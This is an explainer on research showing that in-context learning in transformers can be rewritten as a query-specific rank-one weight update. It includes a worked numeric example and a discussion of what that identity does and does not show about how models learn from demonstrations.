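Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a more general route and show that one can always describe the effect of context as a change to the weights. Let x be the vector that enters a multilayer perceptron when there are no demonstrations, and let a be what the demonstrations add to it through attention. The perceptron first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. With demonstrations, it computes:

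W(x + a) = Wx + Wa

To get the same result from x alone, one has to add a matrix ΔW to the weights such that ΔW x = Wa. This one works, as long as x isn't zero:

ΔW = (Wa)xᵀ / |x|²

Multiplying it by x gives (Wa)(xᵀx) / |x|². Since xᵀx is |x|², the result is Wa. Therefore:

W(x + a) = (W + (Wa)xᵀ / |x|²) x

The added matrix has *rank one*, which means that it turns every input into a multiple of a single vector, here Wa.

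For example, suppose W doubles the first number of a vector and keeps the second, with x = (1, 0) and a = (0, 3). Adding a to the input gives W(1, 3) = (2, 3). If the weights change instead, ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), because Wa = (0, 3) and |x|² = 1. The new matrix, W + ΔW, has the rows (2, 0) and (3, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 0) also gives (2, 3).

The change in the weights is specific to the query. Suppose another query has x = (0, 1) and the demonstrations again add (0, 3). The correct output is W(0, 4) = (0, 4), but the matrix from the first query gives (0, 1), the same output as without demonstrations. The second query needs a ΔW with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3).

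*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every layer and every token position, with a different update at each position. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) adapt it to current architectures and test it on Gemma 3. They asked the model for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. The output was almost the same, but they had to calculate new weights for every token.

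### What the identity settles

For a single forward pass, the identity shows that context can be correctly described either as changing the input to a fixed computation or as changing the computation itself. Both descriptions predict the same output, so measuring that output cannot favour either one. The representation shift is still present under the second description. In Goldwaser and colleagues' construction, the altered model has the same hidden state after each layer as the original model has with the prompt.

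The identity doesn't show that the model computes the weight change. The researchers can calculate the change only after running the model with the prompt and recording the result. The change isn't unique. In the example, any matrix whose first column is (2, 3) gives the right output for (1, 0), and Dherin and colleagues choose the one that alters W least. In principle, one could even put the whole effect of the prompt into the last layer, so the identity can't show where in the network learning happens.

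The result also holds for untrained models and meaningless prompts, and for recurrent networks, an older architecture that is usually worse at in-context learning. So it can't by itself explain why demonstrations improve an answer. Dherin and colleagues write the successive weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way. Their better evidence comes from small transformers trained on linear regression, where the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real training on the same examples and reduced the error at a similar rate.

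The more informative question is how well a single weight change can replace the demonstrations for many queries. In linear attention, the demonstrations add up to one matrix that serves every query. In softmax attention, no single matrix can do this exactly, because the normalisation depends on the query. Dherin and colleagues therefore fitted one approximate weight change to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer transformer trained on regression, and tested it on 100 others. As they fitted it to more queries, its results on new queries came closer to those of the full prompt. The same test on a language model would show how much of what the model takes from the demonstrations is a general rule, and how much it has to work out again for each query.
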